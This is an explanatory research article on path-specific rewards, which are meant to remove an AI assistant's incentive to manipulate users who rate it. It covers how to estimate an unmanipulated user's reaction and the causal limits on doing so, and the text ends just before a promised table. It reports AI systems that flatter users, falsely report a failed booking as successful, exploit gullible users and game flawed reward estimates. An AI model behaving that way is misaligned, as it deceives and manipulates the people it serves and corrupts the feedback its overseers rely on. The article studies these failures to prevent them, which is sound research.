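# Estimating how an unmanipulated user would react: simulated users, fresh raters and relabeled histories

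## The user who was never manipulated, and three ways to stand in for them

Companies that run AI assistants collect reactions from their users, mostly thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and some train the assistant to get more approval. The assistant can get it by giving better answers, but it can also get it by changing the user. Someone who has become frightened, flattered or dependent may approve of a reply they would have dismissed an hour earlier. A proposed remedy, called a path-specific reward, scores the assistant by how the user would have reacted if the assistant had not shifted their beliefs, feelings or trust. That unmanipulated user doesn't exist, so their rating has to be estimated from a substitute. The substitute can be a language model that plays the user, a person who judges the response without having been in the conversation, or a logged conversation in which someone has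 replaced turns or labels.

### Where the incentive comes from

All of this can happen without the assistant intending to manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases the reward the system receives in training. A system can have such an incentive without acting on it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower notion, the control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over a variable when it could gain reward by influencing that variable. This requires a causal chain from the agent's decision through the variable to the reward. In the paper's example, a recommender system earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows shape a reader's opinions, and those opinions shape clicks, which completes the chain. An emotional reader's clicks may be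 easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong emotions can raise the click rate.

Chat assistants have the same chain, with approval in place of clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in training. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses and that this probably amplified the problem. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode is only suggestive evidence.

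*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) deliberately created this situation by training a small language model on approval from simulated users. In one environment, the assistant tries to book a trip, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The model learned to report a successful booking or talk the user out of the trip. In another, a therapy chat, only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward the model for encouraging their bad habits. The model learned to identify those users and encourage the habits, while treating everyone else properly. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows the effect of training on exploitable feedback, but not how much of it real people give.

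Some evidence about real people comes from conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and had a language model flag those with the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The flagged conversations got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. (Conversations in which users showed signs of having already acted against their own values did worse than average, probably because those signs often include regret.) There are at least three possible explanations for the main result: users may have liked the answers on their merits, arrived already wanting validation, or come to like the answers because the conversation had influenced them. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell these apart because they don't know how the same users would have rated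 other responses.

### Taking the user's state out of the score

Designers could try to score the user's state directly, deducting points for each user who ends up anxious or misled. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) doubt that designers can write such a score for things like tastes or political views, and they point out that trying may be unethical. Nobody has a number for, say, how worried a vitamin shop's customers should be about their health.

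Their alternative starts by identifying what they call the delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate influence. For an assistant, it is the part of the user (beliefs, preferences, mood, trust) that the assistant should have no incentive to change. Designers decide what goes into it, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

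The path-specific reward then counts all of an action's effects except those that come through the delicate state. For example, if a reply recommends magnesium tablets, the reward counts any approval it earns for being clear and answering the question, but not approval it earns because an earlier message made the user afraid of a deficiency. To separate the two, the designers calculate the reward with the delicate state fixed at a value that the assistant's actions can't affect. That value is what the user would have felt and believed after dealing instead with a default assistant, a reference behavior that the designers trust not to manipulate.

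The reward therefore requires the counterfactual user's reaction. This is how the same user would react to what the actual assistant did if their delicate state were as the default assistant would have left it.

The unmanipulated user is a hypothetical person whose state of mind comes from a conversation with the default assistant, but who is reacting to a response from the actual assistant. They differ from a user of the default assistant, who would also have received its replies, and from the actual user, whose state the actual assistant has already altered. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they ask how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the quantity they need as the outcome for someone who gets the treatment while their mediator stays where it would have been without the treatment.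 The book warns that this is hard to understand because it crosses two worlds, one with the treatment and one without.

### A supplement seller's assistant

In an invented example, a shop that sells food supplements has an assistant on its website. The assistant opens with either a plain message or an alarming one about hidden deficiencies. It then sends either a sales pitch or a neutral summary of the evidence, and the customer either approves or doesn't.

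A customer is worried with probability 0.2 after the plain opening and 0.8 after the alarming one. Worried customers approve of the pitch with probability 0.9 and of the summary with probability 0.5. For calm customers, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The opening affects approval only through worry, which is the delicate state.

An ordinary approval reward averages over worried and calm customers in their actual proportions. An alarming opening followed by the pitch earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, while the plain opening followed by the summary earns 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. Training on approval therefore pushes the assistant to scare people and then sell to them.

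If the default assistant opens plainly, the path-specific reward uses the plain opening's worry level, 0.2, however the actual assistant opened. The pitch then scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, which is less than the summary scores.

| What the assistant does | Chance that the customer is worried | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opening, summary | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
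| Plain opening, pitch | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alarming opening, summary | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Alarming opening, pitch | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the table, alarm plus pitch earns 0.22 more ordinary reward than plain plus summary, and all of that lead comes from the customer's increased worry. Switching from summary to pitch while worry stays at the plain level lowers the reward by 0.08. Raising worry to the alarm level while keeping the pitch then adds 0.30.

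In the third row, alarm followed by an honest summary scores 0.58, the same as the plain opening, so the path-specific reward no longer favors alarm but doesn't penalize it either. The ordinary reward mildly discouraged this combination, scoring it only 0.52, because frightened customers like the summary a little less. An assistant rewarded equally for both openings might use the alarming one out of habit, or because it does slightly better on some other part of the reward, and most of its customers would then leave worried.

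Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the incentive to influence the delicate state but still allows side effects. It therefore yields safe behavior only if the state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure at the right spots but withstands any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, but judging by the numbers above, a customer's worry about their health is not.

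The result also depends heavily on the default, because the reward protects customers only from departures from it. If the shop declared the alarming opening its default, the worry level to plug in would be 0.8, and the pitch would again score higher, by 0.80 to 0.52.

When the counterfactual begins also matters. In this example it begins at the first message, so the opening and the reply both count as the assistant's conduct and are scored at the plain opening's worry level. Farquhar and colleagues instead define their reward for one decision at a time and take the state as the agent finds it. In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path along a river. An ordinary agent shoves the person into the river and gets a reward of 10, while an agent with the path-specific reward goes the long way round and gets 1. But if the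 person falls into the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path too, which they think is often desirable. It would be undesirable in the shop, because a counterfactual that began at the second message would treat the customer's fright as given, and the pitch would again score 0.80.

Another problem is that the designers may leave relevant variables out of the delicate state. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) cautions that removing the incentive to influence one variable has little practical effect if another variable can act as its proxy. Suppose the alarming message also leads customers to memorize a list of deficiency symptoms. If the designers treat worry as delicate but not knowledge, the assistant may still benefit from alarming customers because they will have memorized the list.

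### Who reacts instead

In a simulation, designers can compute the state an unmanipulated user would be in, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to do it. The most principled is to run the default assistant forward and see what state it leaves the user in. Failing that, designers can use a rule of thumb for how the state develops by itself, or freeze it at its starting value. But with real customers, nobody can directly observe the level of worry. Even if designers knew the right level, someone would still have to react to the pitch in that state of mind, and the substitutes for the unmanipulated user differ mainly in who reacts.

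A **user simulator** is a language model prompted or trained to write a user's messages, choices or ratings. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *The Illusion of Intervention*. Researchers write short personas, which can be as short as "a 30-year-old man", have the simulator play each persona in a conversation with each version of an assistant, and collect its feedback. They hope the feedback will serve as counterfactuals, showing how real users would have responded in the same experiment.

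Some designs give the model more information. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), the model receives a real conversation up to a certain point and writes the user's next message, or a marker that means the user did not reply. With one prompt in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the model writes the next message and rates how satisfied the user is with the assistant's last output.

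In the shop example, researchers would show the simulator the plain opening, have it reply as the customer, then show it the pitch and ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The simulator estimates both parts of the counterfactual, the customer's state of mind and their reaction. Researchers can also restart the simulation with the alarming opening to test it on what is meant to be the same customer, which no experiment on people allows. But both estimates are a model's guesses, and the comparison only works if the simulated customer is otherwise the same in both runs.

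**Fresh raters.** A fresh rater is a person who judges a response without having seen or taken part in the conversation before it. The idea goes back at least to the recommender example. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the reader as they were before any posts changed their opinions. They suggested training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it individually. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* had already suggested a version in which each user sees only one post.

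Studies of dialogue systems use a similar design for other reasons. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), annotators judge how relevant and useful a system's response is after reading different amounts of the preceding dialogue, or none of it.

In the shop's case, the raters would get only the pitch. Their reactions are real human reactions, unaffected by the alarming opening. But each rater brings their own level of worry, which has to stand in for the level the customer would have had after the plain opening. *A First Course in Causal Inference* allows a similar substitution, using one unit's untreated mediator value as a proxy for another's, but only under strong assumptions about how alike the units are.

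**Relabeled histories.** Researchers start with a real user's conversation and change part of it to match what the default assistant would have led to. They can change either the assistant's turns or the labels, and these two methods differ enough to need separate descriptions.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) shows how to replace turns, in an experiment on how a model's earlier answers affect its last one. The experimenters replay the user's messages in order, replace every assistant response except the final one with the word "Acknowledged", and have the same model write the final response again. To estimate approval, one would instead insert the default assistant's turns and keep the actual final response. The original user is no longer available, so someone else has to rate the response, perhaps a simulator or a person who reads the edited transcript. The method supplies a history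 that conveys the state to the rater. The user's messages stay unchanged, including any that replied to a removed turn.

Replacing labels changes the notes attached to a transcript, such as "worried" or "approved", but not the transcript itself. Suppose the shop has logged 1,000 conversations that went from alarm to pitch, with 800 customers marked as worried and 200 as calm. Of the worried customers, 720 (90%) approved, as did 80 (40%) of the calm ones. The plain opening would have left only 200 customers worried, so the researchers relabel 600 as calm and give everyone the approval rate for their new label. Approvals drop from 800 to 180 + 320 = 500, which is the 0.50 in the table. The researchers collect no new reactions, because the approval rates come from real customers in each state. The figure of 200 worried customers has to come from outside these logs, for example from conversations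 that opened plainly.

*RLHS* (2025) also replaces approval labels, but with a different counterfactual. For chatbots that advise people on decisions, it simulates what happens after the user decides, then has a human or AI evaluator give feedback in light of that outcome, rather than asking for satisfaction on the spot. A customer who learns that the tablets did nothing may well rate the pitch lower. This usefully corrects for the customer's wrong forecast, but the evaluator has still been through the original conversation, including the alarm, and someone as frightened as before might keep thanking the shop for the warning.

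## What theory says can be estimated

The unmanipulated user's reaction has an exact definition. Write a for what the assistant did at some turn and ā for what the default assistant would have done. The score for a is then the average, over users and circumstances, of

U(a, Z(ā, ε), ε)

U is the utility, here the approval the assistant receives from this turn on. Z is the user's delicate state, and Z(ā, ε) is the value it would have taken after the default action. The background noise ε covers everything the assistant doesn't influence, such as the user's temperament, how they slept and what they read that morning. The same ε appears in both places, so the formula describes a single user. Two separate draws of ε would combine this user with the delicate state of a different one. Farquhar and colleagues also assume a policy π for the assistant's later turns, which lets them score one action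 at a time.

### Where the formula comes from

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) discusses a drug that gives patients headaches. They treat the headaches with aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. To find out what the drug does apart from the aspirin, a researcher could give everyone the same dose of aspirin and measure the drug's effect, which Pearl calls a controlled effect. The researcher could instead ask how the drug would work if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, which Pearl calls the natural effect.

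The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect for this patient is zero, but its controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not. The path-specific reward is based on a natural effect, with the delicate state in place of the aspirin. Designers therefore have to know how worried each person would have been without the manipulation, rather than decide how worried people ought to be.

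Pearl extends the idea to any set of causal paths. He draws the causes as a graph and marks the arrows whose influence should count. He sets the input along every other arrow to the value it would have had under the reference action. The path-specific effect is the difference the action makes in this altered model.

Farquhar and colleagues apply this to a sequence of decisions. At each turn they divide the world into the delicate state Z and a remainder S, which in a chat could include what the user has typed. They cut the arrows into Z from the assistant's actions and from S, beginning with the current turn, so Z develops as it would have after ā. The effect of a in the altered model is U(a, Z(ā, ε), ε) minus the utility under ā. The second term is the same for every a, so dropping it gives the formula above without changing which action scores best. No path now runs from the action through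 Z to the reward, so by the graphical criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has no control incentive over Z.

### One exchange, and then a conversation

Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that a counterfactual can be well defined mathematically even when experimenters have no way to measure it. Pearl explains this difficulty for the natural effect. To learn how much aspirin a patient would take without the drug, researchers have to withhold the drug, and then they can't observe that same patient as treated. Randomizing people into two groups doesn't help, because the natural effect concerns the same people under both conditions.

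Researchers can get around this for a single exchange by running two experiments. Suppose the assistant sends one message, the message affects how worried the user is, and the user then rates the message. The first experiment measures how many people the default message leaves worried. The second randomly assigns both the message and the level of worry, and measures approval for each combination. Researchers then average approval of the actual message across the worry levels, weighting each level by how often the default message produces it.

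Pearl proves that this works if knowing a person's worry after the default message doesn't help predict how they would rate the actual message at a given level of worry. An anxious temperament could violate this condition, since anxious people may both worry more easily and react more strongly when worried. If researchers can measure temperament, they can do the calculation separately for each group of people with similar temperaments. They would still need a way to set a person's worry without changing anything else about them, which seems hard.

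In a longer conversation even a perfect experimenter gets stuck. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, work out exactly when experiments determine a path-specific effect, assuming no hidden common causes. They fail to determine it when some variable in the middle of the graph meets three conditions:

- the action influences the variable along a path that counts;
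- the variable influences the outcome along a path that counts;
- the variable also influences the outcome along a path that doesn't count.

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it has to behave on one path as if the action had happened and on the other as if it hadn't. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with the condition reversed, so that the trouble arises when no such variable exists. This looks like a slip, since they go on to name S at the next turn as an example of one.)

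In a conversation, the user's own reply can be the witness. Say the assistant opens by asking about symptoms, and some users write out a list. The list helps the assistant give a better answer, and approval earned that way should count. But writing the list also makes people dwell on their symptoms and worry, and approval earned through worry shouldn't count. The graph has four variables:

opening → reply → approval

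opening → reply → worry → approval

To score the opening, designers need to know how the user would reply to the actual opening, for the first path, and how the same user would reply to the default opening, for the second.

The two invented populations below show why this matters. They are adapted from the pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof. Each has three equally common types of user. Any user who writes a list becomes worried. Users approve if the assistant has a list to work from or if they are worried.

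| Type of user | List after the actual opening? | List after the default opening? | Approves in the counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, type A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Population 1, type B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Population 1, type C | Yes | No | Yes |
| Population 2, type A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population 2, type B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Population 2, type C | No | No | No |

In both populations, two thirds of users write a list after the actual opening and one third after the default one. Lists and worry have the same effects in both, so an experiment that makes people write lists, or stops them, also gives identical results. Yet the path-specific score of the actual opening is 100% in the first population and 67% in the second.

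Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that in their model can lead to pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Suppose researchers want to know how the drug would affect survival if antibiotic use were kept at what it would be without the drug. No experiment can measure this effect, because pneumonia affects survival both through the antibiotics and directly. Researchers can estimate the drug's effect with painkiller use held fixed in the same way, because in the model headaches affect survival only through painkillers. A user's reply likewise wouldn't prevent estimation if it mattered only through the user's mood, but the assistant also learns from replies what the user wants.

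### Better experiments

Some counterfactuals that researchers long thought unobservable can be observed. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, imagine auditors who suspect that software for issuing speeding tickets penalizes certain car colors. Color might also affect speed, if other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditors edit footage of a blue car to make the car look red, so the software judges a red car moving at the speed of a blue one. This lets them observe a natural direct effect without assuming anything about how the two situations relate.

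A chat company could similarly let the default assistant hold the conversation and then ask the user to rate the actual assistant's next response. The rating would come from a real person in the state that the default assistant left them in. For influence from earlier turns, this comes closer to the required counterfactual than any of the three substitutes. But it needs new users, so the company can't use it on conversations that have already happened.

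It also stops working once the conversation continues. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a person can go through each causal process only once. They show that even with every possible edit available, experimenters can't sample a counterfactual that needs the same variable under two different conditions, and the symptom list is such a variable. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) then proves that the remaining counterfactuals can't be determined even by combining the results of all the experiments researchers could run. Without further assumptions, the data can at best narrow the range of possible answers.

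### What further assumptions buy

In the symptom example, that range runs from 67% to 100%, with the two populations at its ends. Assuming monotonicity, meaning that an action never has the opposite effect on anyone, can narrow the range. Here it would mean that everyone who would write a list after the default opening would also write one after the actual opening. Only the second population fits this assumption, so the score would be 67%. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) mentions monotonicity as an assumption that can make such probabilities identifiable. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats it as a commitment researchers make on substantive grounds, because no trial can measure the quantity it concerns.

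Another option is to assume that a person's replies to the two openings are independent. The chance that a user writes no list after either opening is then 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and the score is 78%. Independence seems implausible for real people, since someone who likes describing symptoms probably does so whatever the opening. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) compares four classes of causal model that differ in which independences of this kind they assume. So two researchers could agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about whether the data determine the effect.

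Avin and colleagues note that the problem also disappears in linear models, where each cause adds a fixed amount to its effect. Averages are then enough, and there is no need to know which people would have written a list in both cases. But approval is unlikely to be linear in this sense, since the worry about manipulation is largely that frightened people respond to a sales pitch differently from calm ones.

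Farquhar and colleagues can compute their score exactly in a simulation because the designers supply the noise. In a language model, the noise is the random draws that select each word. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) describes how to infer the draws that produced a given text and reuse them after changing the model. A similar method could use the same draws for a simulated user who meets two different openings, so that both runs share one ε.

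This would settle the matter only for the simulated user. Many ways of turning random draws into words produce identical word probabilities but can disagree about what the same user would have written after another opening. The two populations in the table differ in this way. Fitting a simulator to real transcripts can't show which is right, because each real user saw only one opening.

### Three baselines for the missing state

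Farquhar and colleagues' three ways to fill in the delicate state are approximations, and each suits some substitutes better than others.

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state | Closest substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | What the state would become in a conversation with the default assistant | A simulator that talks to the default assistant; a logged history with the default assistant's turns inserted; state labels at rates taken from default conversations |
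| Assumed natural evolution | What a rule predicts from the earlier state | State labels at rates the designers assume |
| Fixed state | The state at the starting point | A simulator with a frozen persona; a fresh rater |

The default policy requires a good model of how the user would have developed. In Farquhar and colleagues' formula, the default replaces only the current action, so Z also depends on the assistant's expected later conduct π. In the default-policy baseline, the default assistant also handles the later turns. That seems better for a chat, because one harmless message followed by twenty manipulative ones would make a poor reference.

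A rule for natural evolution could be that an anxious person calms down somewhat over an hour. Such a rule is only as accurate as the designers' knowledge of how people's moods change.

The simplest baseline holds the user's state fixed, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest when designers can record the initial state and expect little change. It is misleading when the default assistant would have changed the user for the better. If a user arrives in a panic that a sensible assistant would have calmed, responses are still scored by how the panicked user would react, so a response that appeals to panic scores well. Fresh raters only roughly match this baseline, because they bring their own state.

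### The independence test

All three baselines require that the estimated state not depend on the action under evaluation or on anything that action causes.

The reason follows from the graphical criterion. Suppose designers estimate the user's state from the next message the user writes. The assistant's action affects that message, which affects the estimate and therefore the reward. This restores the path that the designers removed. If worried users approve more readily, the assistant can raise its score by getting people to write messages that sound worried, most obviously by worrying them.

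In practice, designers can hold everything before the turn constant, vary what the assistant does, and check whether the estimated state moves.

**Simulators.** A simulator can easily fail if a single prompt contains both the conversation and the response to rate, because the model then infers who the user is partly from the response. If the response urges the user to act before it is too late, the model may infer that this user has reason to be afraid and rate the response as a frightened person would. The assistant can then get a higher rating by writing text that suggests a receptive reader, without frightening any real user.

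A safer design has the simulator specify the user's state before it sees the response, then rate the response with that state in the prompt. But the model's rating might not follow the specified state, so designers would also have to test whether it does.

**Fresh raters.** Earlier turns can't have manipulated a fresh rater, who never saw them, but the response itself still can. If it contains both the scare and the pitch, it can scare the rater in the first paragraph and sell to them in the second. The one-post-per-user recommender in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* has the same problem, because a post can still influence the click it receives. The chat company's experiment would have it too, since its users also read the response before they rate it.

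Relabeling a history replaces the assistant's turns but keeps the user's later turns, which still reflect what the assistant originally wrote. If an alarming message from the assistant led the user to ask whether they should see a doctor tonight, that question stays in the edited transcript, and whoever rates the final response will see a frightened user. Designers could cut the user's later turns, which loses information, or have a model rewrite them, which turns the method into user simulation.

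Whether replaced labels pass the test depends on where the new labels come from. A rate of worry measured in separate conversations with the default assistant passes. A classifier that estimates from the original transcript how worried the user would otherwise have been probably fails, because the assistant wrote half of that transcript.

Even if an estimate passes the test, the assistant may still frighten users as a side effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that excludes such effects. Roughly, they count an outcome as intended if some other action that was guaranteed to bring it about would serve the agent's objective equally well. They prove that the graphical conditions for intention match those for a control incentive, so by their definition the fright would be unintended.

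### A wrong value or a reopened incentive

An estimate can pass the independence test and still be inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will sometimes be wrong, but say that all three baselines still remove the control incentive. In the supplement shop, the sales pitch outscores the honest summary once more than a third of customers are worried. If the default assistant would leave 40% worried but the designers assume 20%, training will favor the summary, even though the pitch would score higher with the correct figure. The assistant still gains nothing by scaring people, because the designers use 20% whatever it does.

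A simulator might also get the average level of worry exactly right across a test set, yet raise its estimate a little whenever the assistant sounds alarming. It would do very well in a comparison of averages, but training would reward the assistant for sounding alarming. This error seems more dangerous than a constant one, because an optimizer searches for whatever raises the score, while a constant error stays the same size however long training runs. For the same reason, a simulator's accuracy on ordinary conversations is weak evidence that it is safe to train against.

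The test covers only the estimate of the user's state. The estimated reaction must depend on the response in order to score it, so the assistant can always exploit mistakes in that estimate. If a simulated customer overrates long answers, the assistant will learn to write long answers even if the simulator's estimate of the customer's worry never changes.

### Where the counterfactual starts

The mathematics works with any starting point, and Farquhar and colleagues don't settle on one. Their formula for the fixed baseline uses the state at the current decision, their prose suggests the initial state, and their recommender experiment uses users' preferences at the start of the run.

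If the estimate starts at the current turn, it includes any fear the user already feels, but that alone doesn't give the assistant a reason to cause fear. Farquhar and colleagues score an opening message as if the user's state followed its default course through all later turns, so the message gets no credit for later reward that results from fear it causes.

That protection disappears if designers take the natural shortcut of scoring each reply using the user's state just before it, then training the assistant on the total score for the whole conversation. The reply scored higher because the opening had frightened the user, and training on the total credits the opening with that score. Each turn passes the independence test for its own action, but later scores depend on what earlier actions caused.

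Starting at the first message avoids this but makes estimation harder. By turn forty, the counterfactual user has had a different conversation from the real user. They may not know what "the second option" refers to, and each earlier reply they would have written is another potential recanting witness. For an assistant that people use daily, even the first message may be too late, because last week's conversation could already have influenced the user.

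Perhaps no choice avoids both problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. For a chat assistant, starting at the first message and treating the whole conversation as the unit of training seems the better default, at least where conversations are short enough to simulate plausibly. Starting at the current turn makes estimation easier and may be enough if designers have other reasons to trust the earlier turns.

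### Beliefs that inform and alarm

Suppose an assistant correctly tells a customer that magnesium tablets can interfere with their antibiotic. The customer is rightly worried and approves of the advice to wait. If the designers treat all beliefs as delicate, the score comes from a customer who never learned about the interaction and may find the advice pointless. The problem is even worse for a tutor, since nearly everything useful a tutor does works by changing beliefs. But if the designers leave beliefs out of the delicate state, a false warning can earn as much approval as a true one.

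Treating knowledge as ordinary state and fear as delicate is difficult because the same sentence often produces both. In logged conversations, nearly everyone who read the warning will have both, so a model trained on the logs can't be used to separate the effect of knowledge on approval from the effect of fear. The few who learned the fact and stayed calm may be unusual (nurses, for example), and everyone's reactions would then be estimated from theirs.

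*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) offers a more promising route. It divides a treatment into components that an experimenter could in principle vary separately, which turns a question about two incompatible worlds into one about an ordinary experiment. For a chat message, the components could be the fact and the tone. Researchers would send the same warning in a plain and an alarming version and compare the reactions. This works for much everyday manipulation, but some facts are frightening in any tone, such as the news that a lump needs attention this week.

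Designers can also have the default assistant provide the information. If it would have given the same warning plainly, the counterfactual customer knows about the drug interaction and is as worried as a plain warning would make them, so the score discounts only the extra fear. This works only if the default assistant can provide the same information as the actual one. When a more capable assistant detects an interaction that the default would have missed, the counterfactual customer doesn't know about it, and the better assistant gets no credit for approval that depends on that knowledge.

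Designers could instead give the counterfactual customer true beliefs, which amounts to Pearl's controlled effect with the truth as the fixed value. The customer would then know about the interaction whether or not either assistant had mentioned it. This may work for drug interactions, which designers can look up. For political opinions or matters of taste, someone would have to write down what the user ought to think, which is the problem that led Farquhar and colleagues to define a delicate state.

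## Experiments in which the user is a program

If the user is a program, the experimenter can compute what state the default assistant would have left the user in and check any other estimate against this correct answer. However, these users change only in the ways their author thought of.

### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. The simpler one is the ice-cream example, where a person blocks the short path along a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three possible actions:

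| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The path-specific agent takes the long way because it scores its actions as if the person always stays on the path. Under that assumption, the short path has no value whether or not the agent barges.

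Farquhar and colleagues then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally barged by accident, and once the person was in the river, it deliberately took the short path. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. Because this world is so simple, they could also write down the reward they actually wanted, which deducts 11 for barging. Under that reward, the ordinary agent, which always barges, scored −1. The path-specific agent scored 0.9 with the random actions and 1 without them.

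If the designers had fixed the person's position at the start of the episode rather than at each decision, the short path would still have counted as worthless, so the agent would have taken the long path past a person already in the water.

### Readers whose interests drift

In the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't write such a corrected reward because they didn't know what readers' tastes ought to be. They used the simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program samples some users, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. Users click with a probability that depends on their interest in that type. Those who click become more loyal, so the program samples them more often. Users also become more interested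 in whatever the network showed them.

Each network learns only from immediate clicks, which gives it no incentive to change readers in ways that would earn more clicks later. A second layer of training creates that incentive. Every ten steps, the program replaces the worst networks in a population with copies of the best, and a network may be among the best because it has already made its readers predictable. Krueger and colleagues found that this layer made readers' interests drift faster and further, although at equal accuracy the extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%.

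Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by recommending well. They changed only the score that decides which networks get copied, calculating it with substitute interests instead of users' current ones. The fixed baseline used users' initial interests. The policy baseline used the interests they would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favorite article type strengthens slightly at every step.

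Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

The near-tie and the ease of the calculation are probably both due in large part to the simulation. Interests update at a tenth the rate of loyalty, so the three substitutes may never have differed much. A chat user can become frightened within one message, and then the choice of baseline could matter much more. The calculation was easy because the designers already had the equations for how interests change and didn't have to learn them from data.

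Readers' interests still drifted somewhat. Even a recommender that picked at random caused some drift, because readers grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing them the same topics, and it does so whether or not its training rewards the change in their interests. So readers' interests aren't stable in the sense the method needs.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context-swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move each network to another copy at every step, so if a network makes its readers predictable, the network that replaces it gets the benefit. In their own tests, they found that this mostly worked in two deliberately tiny problems but was ineffective in the recommender.

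Farquhar and colleagues' runs suggest why. Swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift. But the variety of readers kept the networks from fitting too closely to any one group, so they eventually became more accurate and caused more drift. An experimenter who stopped early would have thought the remedy worked. Farquhar and colleagues add that each network returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also diverge over time, so their readers eventually have different histories and are no longer counterfactual versions of each other.

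### Learning the user from logs

A company doesn't have the equations for its users, only logs of what it showed them and what they chose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested how well a model could estimate users' preferences from such logs. They programmed simulated users with known preferences and hid those preferences from the model.

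The dataset contains 10,000 sequences of ten choices each, logged under a mixture of recommenders. A neural network trained on three quarters of these sequences reads a user's past menus and choices and estimates the user's next preferences. An assumed choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next menu, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual picks. The training data does not include the users' preferences.

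The network can forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed by simulating users' choices one step at a time. At each step, the new recommender offers a menu, the network estimates the user's preferences, and the program draws a choice and adds it to the history as if it had happened. Repeating this gives one possible future, and averaging many futures gives the forecast. The method was tested on a recommender that shows random items, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The forecast for 1,000 simulated users looked much like the actual preference shifts of 1,000 programmed users. On held-out logs, the network also did about as well as an exact calculation from the users' true equations, even with a somewhat wrong choice rule.

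Manipulative recommenders are a harder test. Carroll and colleagues trained some recommenders for engagement alone and others with a penalty for shifting preferences. They then rated the items users ended up with in three ways: by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had with the random recommender. The last rating comes close to the counterfactual user's reaction, with items from the actual system and preferences from the default one. (It isn't quite the same, because the user whose preferences had shifted chose the item from the menu.)

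The table compares the true ratings with those estimated by the learned model.

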